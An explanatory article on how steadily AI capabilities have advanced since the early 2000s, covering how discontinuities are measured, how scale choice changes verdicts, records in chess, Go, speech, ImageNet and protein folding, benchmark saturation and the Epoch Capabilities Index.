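# How steady AI progress has been since the early 2000s, and what that means for forecasts

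## What steady progress means and how it can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for tasks people normally do by thinking, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. These systems have improved greatly since the early 2000s, but researchers disagree about how steadily. Some see a roughly constant pace, some see jumps separated by years of slower progress, and others think the pace has increased.

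Whether progress is steady matters most to forecasters. If a quantity has grown by about the same amount every year, a forecaster can extend the line to predict next year's value. The prediction will be wrong if there is a sudden jump or a lasting change in the rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI, tested this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took the trend among the best models as of the start of September 2024, a date they chose because it was about the worst one for the method, and extended it over the following year. The line was slightly too low, probably because companies had begun to release a new kind of model.

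In the 2000s, engineers mostly wrote rules by hand or used statistical methods that learned from modest amounts of data. Chess programs searched millions of positions and scored them with formulas that programmers had tuned. Translation programs counted how often a phrase in one language matched a phrase in another. From about 2012, deep learning replaced much of this earlier work, first in image and speech recognition. Deep learning uses neural networks, programs made up of many layers of simple numerical units, to learn from examples which features of the data matter. From about 2018, researchers trained large language models. These neural networks learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text and can then answer questions or write code without separate training for each task.

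Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, arrived in 2024. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) dates the first, OpenAI's o1-preview, to 12 September of that year. Companies have since used such models to build agents, which are programs that use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The word "reasoning" covers several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists more computation at the time of answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and the written-out reasoning itself. These changes came within a few months of each other, so a bend in a graph of AI progress in 2024 has no single obvious cause.

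### Capability, maturity and use

A system's capability is what it can do under test conditions. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A technology's maturity is how close it is to proven use in its real setting, which engineers rate on a scale of readiness levels from 1 to 9. For example, a program that solves half the cases in a medical test has a capability worth reporting but is not mature enough for any hospital to rely on.

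Adoption is a separate measure of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and then checked by researchers, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when widely used products contain it. Measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security come later still. A forecaster and an economist can therefore both be right if the first expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and the second expects no major effect on labour until 2045.

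The gaps between these dates vary too much for one date to stand in for another. Sarma and colleagues recount that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Adoption can look smooth even when capability has improved unevenly, and vice versa.

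Most studies of pace follow the frontier, the best result that any system has achieved up to a given date. They usually keep only models that beat every earlier release on the day they came out. The frontier never falls, and the timing of its steps depends on when companies choose to publish. If a company holds back a strong model for six months, the frontier may stay flat and then jump, even though progress inside the company did not follow that pattern. Frequent small releases can instead look like faster progress. To guard against these distortions, Epoch AI also ran its analysis on data that filled the gaps between successive records with straight lines and gave every day equal weight.

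### Changes of level and changes of slope

Progress is steady when the rate of improvement stays constant on a stated scale over a stated period. A discontinuity is a single advance that is far above the earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

Years gained at once = (new value − value the trend predicted for that date) ÷ earlier yearly rate

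AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new invention reaches 800, which is 190 units above the prediction. At 2 units a year, that is a discontinuity of 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses a 2007 step in computer chess as an illustration. By the same measure, that step was worth a little over five years, which is below the threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

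The formula does not count a late catch-up as a discontinuity, because the predicted value includes the progress expected over the years that have passed. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress comes at once, the discontinuity is zero. The formula also does not work for the first step from zero, because the earlier rate is zero and any advance would equal infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets these cases aside because every measure has one and it is rarely informative.

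An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, while a discontinuity is a one-off jump in its level. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year. If it jumps by 10 units and then keeps rising at the same rate, forecasts from the old trend line will be 10 units too low every year, and raising the line by 10 units will correct them all. If the rate instead doubles to 4 units a year, forecasts from the old line will be 2 units too low after one year and 20 units too low after ten. The jump causes the larger error for the first few years, but the acceleration causes the larger error in the long run.

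Researchers can't tell from one surprising result whether progress has jumped once or the trend has become faster. Under AI Impacts' rule of thumb, the old trend continues after one fast step, and a new, faster trend begins after two in a row. Researchers usually state an acceleration as a ratio of slopes. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its composite index of many benchmarks grew about 90% faster from April 2024, which means the later slope is about 1.9 times the earlier one.

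Some scenarios that people describe as sudden leaps are accelerations under these definitions. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each step comes a little faster than the one before, even if no single step is far above the trend. AI Impacts acknowledges that if this feedback loop sped up fast enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

### The same progress on different scales

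All of these definitions need a scale, and on a different scale the verdict can change. Benchmark scores show this most plainly, because they cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A common way to model them, which Ho and colleagues use, is the logistic curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores climb as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The value of a is large when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and small when they range from easy to very hard.

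Now let ability rise by exactly 2 units every year, from 4 units below the difficulty to 4 units above it.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score, a = 0.5 | Score, a = 1 | Score, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | +2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | +4 | 88% | 98% | 100% |

With a = 1, the scores run 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%. An observer who sees only the scores will report a stall, a leap and a plateau, although the improvement was steady. The formula for discontinuities also finds a jump. The first year's gain of 10 points sets the trend, the second year's gain is 38 points, and the excess of 28 points counts as almost three years of progress gained at once. The same improvement looks nearly even on the benchmark with the widest mix of tasks and abrupt on the narrowest.

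MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) reports that AI systems still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. It also cites evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, a view that the MIT group disputes. The two observations are compatible on a logistic curve. With a = 1 and ability rising steadily by 2 units a year, a system that fails 95% of the time will succeed 95% of the time just under three years later. A low success rate is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do the work unless one also knows how steep the curve is.

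Exponential growth raises a similar problem, because it is steady in percentage terms but accelerates in absolute terms. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year gains 1, then 2, then 4, then 8. Its curve keeps getting steeper on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends on which trend it is compared with. After ten doublings the quantity is 1,024, having gained an average of about 102 a year, and the eleventh doubling adds another 1,024. That gain is a nine-year discontinuity if the earlier trend is treated as linear, but no discontinuity if it is treated as exponential. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to a researcher's judgement and favors an exponential trend when in doubt, which makes a rising curve less likely to count as a jump.

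The best-known exponential trend in AI is in METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curve, so that progress becomes roughly linear. Ho and colleagues compared the horizon with their own ability scale and found that one extra unit of ability goes with a horizon about 40 times as long. Progress by the same models can therefore look roughly linear on the ability scale but exponential when measured by time horizon. A good exponential fit to past data doesn't settle what comes next, because the lower part of an S-shaped curve looks much the same. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits separate curves for base models and reasoning, each with a turning point. It projects a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, whereas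 METR's trend keeps climbing.

We can't assume that the ability scale is the true one and the others distort it, because its units depend on an assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape, which can be shifted or stretched but not otherwise changed. Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the data would still show which of two models is better, but not how much better, which we need to know to tell whether the rate of progress is constant.

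### Saturation and broken series

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates systems. The ceiling may be below 100%, since some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still well short of the ceiling. After stagnation, a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Faults in the test can also produce a plateau. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, some of the automatic checks reject programs that work.

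Their study covered 60 benchmarks for language models. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, then converted the result into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the top models cannot be told apart. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. High saturation was common even among newer benchmarks. It affected 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant.

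The count of 29 is less reliable than it looks. The index ignores how far scores are from the maximum, so it can also be high when progress has stalled below it. It also depends on test size, which Akhtar and colleagues replace with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their method gives an index of 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Using the full number of questions gives 0.05, which is low. They report that when they used full test sizes throughout, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed. There is good evidence that many benchmarks saturate quickly, but the exact share is uncertain.

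When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start again near zero. Early language models would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although some of them were clearly better than others. Ho and colleagues expect that two recent reasoning models of different strength would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday inference. Neither test covers the whole period, so neither can show whether the rate of improvement changed between the early models and the recent ones.

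To join two such records, researchers need models with informative scores on both tests, but few models have them at the point where the records meet. Scores on the older test are often near the maximum by then, where small errors matter more. On the logistic scale with a = 1, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated ability by 0.04 units near a score of 50%, but by 0.7 units between 98% and 99%. The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem. Few models do well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates how hard these tests are. If a long graph bends in the year when researchers switched tests, the switch may have caused the bend.

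## Records on single tasks since 2000

A few AI tasks have kept the same measure for a decade or more, so researchers can track their progress without combining results from different tests. The best documented are chess, Go, speech recognition, image recognition and protein structure prediction. Their records include decades of steady progress, long plateaus and some sudden jumps. Even when the measure stays the same, a change in testing conditions can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

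### Chess

Researchers rate chess programs on the Elo scale, which estimates each player's strength from the results of games. If one player leads another by d rating points, that player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. This is a logistic curve, like the one for benchmark scores, but the rating scale has no ceiling because the opponents improve along with the programs.

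Most histories of computer chess rely on the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by AI Impacts, notes that by 2006 the leader, Rybka 1.2, was rated 2902, above the best human rating of the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. (IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating.) In November 2024 the site Techno-Science gave the leader's rating as 3586 (Adrien 2024). The average gain was about 58 points a year up to 2006 and just under 40 a year afterwards. The rating scale may explain part of the slowdown, because very strong programs draw most of their games and draws narrow the gaps between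 ratings.

Chess ratings rose smoothly, with one exception. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Grace (2013) found fairly even gains of 50 rating points a year between 1985 and 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers 1984 to 2018 and reports no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on a linear trend. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. AI Impacts had earlier dated a slightly larger jump to 2007, based on the same rating list.

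Much of the 2008 step came from the testers' new computers. Grace reports that the SSDF doubled its processor speed, quadrupled the number of processor cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system, and that the average program on the list gained 120 points. The step equalled four years of progress at 50 points a year, or 200 points, so the new equipment explains more than half of it. The rest came from better software. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped. Grace then found almost no further progress up to 2013.

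Several well-known charts of computer chess draw on the SSDF's rating list, so their agreement adds little evidence. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes its figures up to 2019 from Chess.com, which got them mainly from the SSDF. AI Impacts copied the SSDF figures from Wikipedia without checking them.

Chess programs are now far stronger than any human player. Two different approaches reached almost the same level. Leela Chess Zero, built around a neural network that learned by playing itself, was 4 points behind the leader, Stockfish, in the ratings Adrien reported. Stockfish has also used a small neural network to judge positions since 2020, although Adrien describes it as essentially a brute-force program.

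### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and each stone is worth roughly one amateur rank. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was much less even over shorter periods. In a series of challenge matches against young human players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change over another three years. Some of this unevenness arose because the organisers set handicaps in steps of two stones.

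*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote in March 2016, describes a slowdown in the progress of Go programs, followed by a burst. Facebook's program gained two or three ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, a leading program, briefly reached 7 dan. Both programs had added neural networks. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search procedure to look ahead. AlphaGo went on to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

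How much AlphaGo improved on earlier Go programs depends heavily on which version one counts. Brundage notes that its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), far more than any earlier Go program, and that its team of 15 to 20 people was unusually large. In DeepMind's tests, the version with a single GPU had an Elo rating of about 2200, while the largest was well above 3000. Silver, Huang and colleagues, who built AlphaGo, rated Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, at about 1930 and a large version of AlphaGo at 3140.

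European Go organisers count 100 rating points as one amateur rank, and the old pace was one rank a year, so 100 points is roughly a year of progress at that pace. By this measure, the large version was about twelve years ahead of the trend and the single-GPU version less than three. The conversion is crude because the two rating systems differ. Still, AlphaGo passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity only if the extra hardware counts as part of the advance.

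AI Impacts has not published its own measurement for AlphaGo. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers chess and image recognition but has no case study of Go. In its discussion of AGI, AI Impacts wrote that it had not investigated claims of a jump by AlphaZero, a successor that plays several games. Its only dated finding on Go is in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, where Grace (2020) concluded that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and reached the level of the best human in 2017, so crossing that range took at least thirty years.

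Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of sudden advances in AI, reads AlphaGo as evidence for such advances. In a passage that Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reproduces, he argues that AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI techniques, yet broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Brundage would compare programs only after adjusting for hardware, data and effort, and by that standard he doubts there was much of a break. His adjustment isolates the improvement in algorithms, but forecasting when programs will beat the best humans also requires predicting whether a rich company will suddenly decide to try.

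The old trend still predicted the date of superhuman Go well, because the slowdown and the later burst roughly cancelled out. As Brundage recounts, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend line in 2011 and expected superhuman Go in four years, which was about a year too early. Go programs have since moved beyond human level. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that a new version of AlphaGo had won 89 of 100 games against the version that defeated Ke Jie. Go programs still misjudge some positions, however. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, by steering it into such positions.

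### Conversational speech

The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Researchers often test on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Error rates fell during the 1990s but changed little in the 2000s. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger K. Moore argued that progress was approaching a limit, with 20–50% of words in conversational speech still wrong. Grace cites him along with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that most language and vision software levelled off well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly.

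The plateau in speech recognition was already ending in 2011, when Seide, Li and Yu, then at Microsoft, replaced the statistical model that matched sounds to parts of words with a deep neural network. With both systems trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the error rate on one Switchboard test fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. But in a 2012 review, Hinton, Deng and colleagues listed an older system that had reached 17.1% on the same test with about 2,000 hours of training data, so the new method improved the best result by about one point.

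Speech recognition began improving much faster in 2011, with only a small initial jump in accuracy. The error rate fell by about 17% a year from 2011 to 2017, after barely moving for a decade. IBM reported an error rate of 8.0% in 2015, and Microsoft reported 5.9% in 2016 and 5.1% in 2017. People who saw the controlled comparison in 2011 could easily have taken the change for a leap.

Two studies that Grace cites found that speech recognition errors on broadcast news fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. In 2003, during the flat years, Moore extended similar trends and estimated that systems would make no errors after 600,000 to 10 million hours of training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours in 2022, and it still made mistakes, as one would expect if gains shrink when the error rate gets close to zero.

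On the Switchboard test, speech recognition systems have matched professional transcribers, whose error rate Microsoft put at 5.9% and IBM at 5.1%. Researchers can no longer learn much about new systems from this test. They have turned to harder recordings, such as those of several people talking over each other in a room, on which error rates stayed considerably higher.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and required programs to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. The usual measure, top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among a program's five guesses. The winning errors below come from the organisers' published results. The log-odds column shows the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. On this scale, a fall from 4% to 2% error is much larger than a fall from 30% to 28%.

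| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Log-odds of success | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | 0.93 | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 2.02 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 2.63 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 3.30 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 3.77 | 0.29 |

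The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two GPUs. No other team that year had an error rate below 25%, so without AlexNet the best result would have been no better than the year before.

AlexNet's 2012 result was about three or four years ahead of the trend from 2010 to 2011, depending on the measure. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, which would put it at 23.4% in 2012 if the trend had continued. AlexNet's 16.4% was 7.0 points better, equal to 2.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.122 from 2010 to 2011, which would put them at 1.178 in 2012. AlexNet reached 1.629, which was 0.451 higher, equal to 3.7 years of progress.

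AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports three years for the plain error rate, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal (1 ÷ error). Log-odds therefore falls between the first two. All of these are below the ten-year threshold, so AI Impacts does not count AlexNet as a substantial discontinuity. AlexNet's developers also published an error of 15.3%, reached with additional training images, which gives similar results of 3.4 years in percentage points and 4.4 in log-odds.

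However, two years of results are a very weak basis for this verdict. They give only one yearly change, so nobody can tell whether 2.4 points was typical. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the old trend would have been 1.0 point a year, and AlexNet would have counted as a ten-year discontinuity in percentage points. In log-odds, a 2011 error rate of 27.0% would have been enough. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". The contest results can neither establish nor rule out a substantial discontinuity.

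AlexNet's gain in 2012 was a leap in percentage points, larger than that of any later year, but the gains in 2014 and 2015 were larger in log-odds. Log-odds gains averaged 0.56 a year between 2011 and 2015, more than four times the gain from 2010 to 2011. If the 2013 to 2017 average of 0.43 a year had been the normal pace all along, AlexNet would have been only about four months ahead of it. On this scale, 2012 looks like the first year of a faster period that lasted until 2015, after which progress slowed.

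Neural networks passed the best recorded human result in the ImageNet image-classification contest by 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the better of the two people who labelled test images for comparison had a top-5 error rate of 5.1%, and the 2015 winner had a lower one. The contest ended in 2017, and its top-5 measure is saturated.

### Protein structure

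Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have received only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

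The hardest targets are proteins with no similar known structure to use as a template. According to DeepMind's account of the 2020 contest, the winning team's median score on these targets stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018. In 2020, a redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 across all targets.

Measuring the jump in years of earlier progress is almost meaningless here because the earlier trend was nearly flat. If the trend was half a point a year, the 2018 result was a discontinuity of more than thirty years, but if it was a tenth of a point, the discontinuity was more than 150 years. The proteins also change from one contest to the next, so harder targets could have hidden some improvement before 2016. Even so, extending the trend from 2016 would have given badly wrong forecasts twice.

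Forecasters would have had some warning of the 2018 jump if they had watched how well programs predicted which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. Many programs did this before predicting the whole shape. The organisers report that the best program's precision on this task rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The gains came from comparing the sequences of related proteins and from deep learning, and they began before AlphaFold entered. The 2018 jump also looks less abrupt if one takes the best prediction any team made for each hard target. The average score of these predictions rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, a smaller increase than the winning team's.

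Programs can now predict the structure of most single proteins with high accuracy. The contest has moved on to groups of proteins that bind together, RNA, and how proteins bind drug-like molecules. Programs could still improve a lot on several of these tasks.

### Gains in six fields of computing

Progress on all five tasks changed when neural networks arrived. Grace's 2013 report describes earlier progress in six domains and distinguishes gains from better algorithms from gains from faster computers. Some of the domains include problems that are not usually called AI. Boolean satisfiability, for example, is the problem of finding true and false values that make a logical formula true, and mixed integer programming covers planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

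| Domain | Typical yearly gain | Share due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% better performance | None, tests used fixed hardware |
| Games: chess | About 50 Elo points | About half |
| Games: Go | About one stone | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | No single rate | About half |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled | None, programs ran on modern hardware |
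| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

Across these fields, Grace estimates that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total. The estimates are noisy, especially for chess, where researchers disagree about how many rating points a faster processor adds. Progress in factoring is even harder to divide between hardware and algorithms, because the processor time used for record results also grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990.

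Grace concluded that progress was usually incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years, though the averages hide large differences between individual problems. She compared solving times from satisfiability contests two years apart for the same types of randomly generated problem. By one of her measures, the types that had taken more than 100 seconds became 76% faster to solve per year on average, while those that had taken less than a second became 25% slower.

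Her data stop in 2013, soon after the advances in speech and image recognition. She noted faster recent progress on some vision tasks but described machine learning in general as having steeply diminishing returns. In a summary of her report, AI Impacts adds that by 2017 observers had seen machine learning speed up.

### How common are jumps?

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for a broader sample of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded their scores. For the benchmarks with enough data, they tracked the best result over time and used an algorithm to group the curves by shape.

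Ott and colleagues found that, of 1,079 benchmark curves, 460 (43%) rose more or less continuously. Another 378 (35%) came close to their highest value early and then gained little. The remaining 241 (22%) stayed flat for some time and then rose sharply, so such bursts are fairly common on single benchmarks. They also found a slight cluster of large gains in language processing around 2018 and 2019, when many tests were new and models were improving quickly.

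These percentages cover only the 654 of 3,765 benchmarks that had a curve with at least five successive records spread over at least a year. Some benchmarks had several curves, one for each scoring method, so the 1,079 curves are not independent. The grouping also does not distinguish between saturation, stagnation and a loss of interest among researchers.

The end date also affects how large an advance looks. For their maps of progress, Ott and colleagues divide each gain by the total improvement between a benchmark's first and last result. If the ImageNet contest had stopped in 2012, AlexNet's 9.4 points would be 80% of all progress. With the results up to 2017 included, they are 36%. A recent advance will therefore tend to look larger on this measure than it will a few years later.

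### Which tasks people remember

People write histories of chess, Go, image recognition and protein folding partly because each had a famous breakthrough, so a sample of such cases will contain too many jumps. AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and therefore treats its count as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur. This makes its results for chess and AlexNet more informative, since both were candidates for a large discontinuity and neither qualified.

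Results on satisfiability problems suggest how large the bias can be. In regular contests, performance improved by 5–15% a year. Grace compares this with problems that the computer scientist João Marques-Silva chose in hindsight to illustrate fast progress. On one, the solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. On another, it fell from 41 seconds in 1994 to 0.02 seconds in 2001, a cut of about two-thirds a year. It is unclear what hardware was used, but faster computers alone could not explain the difference. Grace recommends relying on contests and on problems chosen before anyone knew the results.

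Effort is harder to correct for, because researchers move to tasks where progress has already begun. Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs before 2013. Facebook and Google joined in once neural networks looked promising, and within about two years a program was playing Go at a superhuman level. Progress sped up partly because of the new method and partly because of the people and computers it attracted. Other tasks are neglected, and about half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from fewer than three points in time. A flat record on such a benchmark may only mean that hardly anyone tried, and results could soon improve if a well-funded team took an interest.

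## Scales that compare models across generations

Chess programs have kept the same rating scale for four decades, but Epoch AI reports that benchmarks for language models tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark can rank models only when their scores fall in the middle of its range, and Epoch AI points out that models now pass through the middle too quickly to leave a long record.

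Two scales cover a longer period, although neither goes back before 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR's time horizon is based on a single collection of tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

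The ECI grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues. Their logistic curve, with ability C, difficulty D and slope a, is easiest to work with in log-odds:

log-odds of the score = a × (C − D)

The formula lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. If the slope is 1, their log-odds are 0 and 2, so the newer model is 2 units better. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, the newer model scores 27% and the newest scores 73%. Their log-odds are −1 and 1, another gap of 2 units. The newest model is therefore 4 units better than the old one, and the formula predicts a score of 98% for it on the easy benchmark.

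The slopes are unknown too, and have to be estimated from models that share several benchmarks. If two models differ by 2 in log-odds on one benchmark and by 4 on another, the second slope is twice as steep. Real scores never fit perfectly, so Ho and colleagues chose all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on large values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that abilities rise steadily over time.

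The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding 10 to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

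Percentage differences between ECI scores are therefore not meaningful. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI but 46% higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, where the strongest setting of GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. Ratios between differences don't depend on the units, so if one year's gain is twice the previous year's on one of these scales, it is also twice as large on the other.

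Slopes also explain why some benchmarks saturate so fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI measured the frontier's pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that pace, the best models' scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on one like WeirdML.

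### The Bayesian revision

Epoch AI originally fitted the index by least squares, as Ho and colleagues had done. Its report on the move to a Bayesian model is dated 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. A Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range to plausible ones. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

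Under least squares, an error of 10 percentage points counts the same on every benchmark and at every level of performance. The Bayesian model estimates each benchmark's noise separately, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. It also assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 points around 50%, they are assumed to vary by only 2.8 points around 98%. To enter the index, an AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range give little information about its ability.

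Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values for each model, along with an interval that contains 90% of them. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. The revision describes the uncertainty in each score better, but it doesn't give the units a firmer basis, because the logistic curve is unchanged.

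These intervals are wide enough to obscure the difference between two successive records. Epoch AI gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. OpenAI's o3, released about two weeks later, scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The gap of 2.4 points equals two months of progress at the recent pace, but the intervals overlap, so it may be mostly noise. Trends over many models are much more reliable than the measured difference between any two successive records.

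### Weak points of the index

The overall trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the runs. They also looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies publicly report than on others, which equals two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

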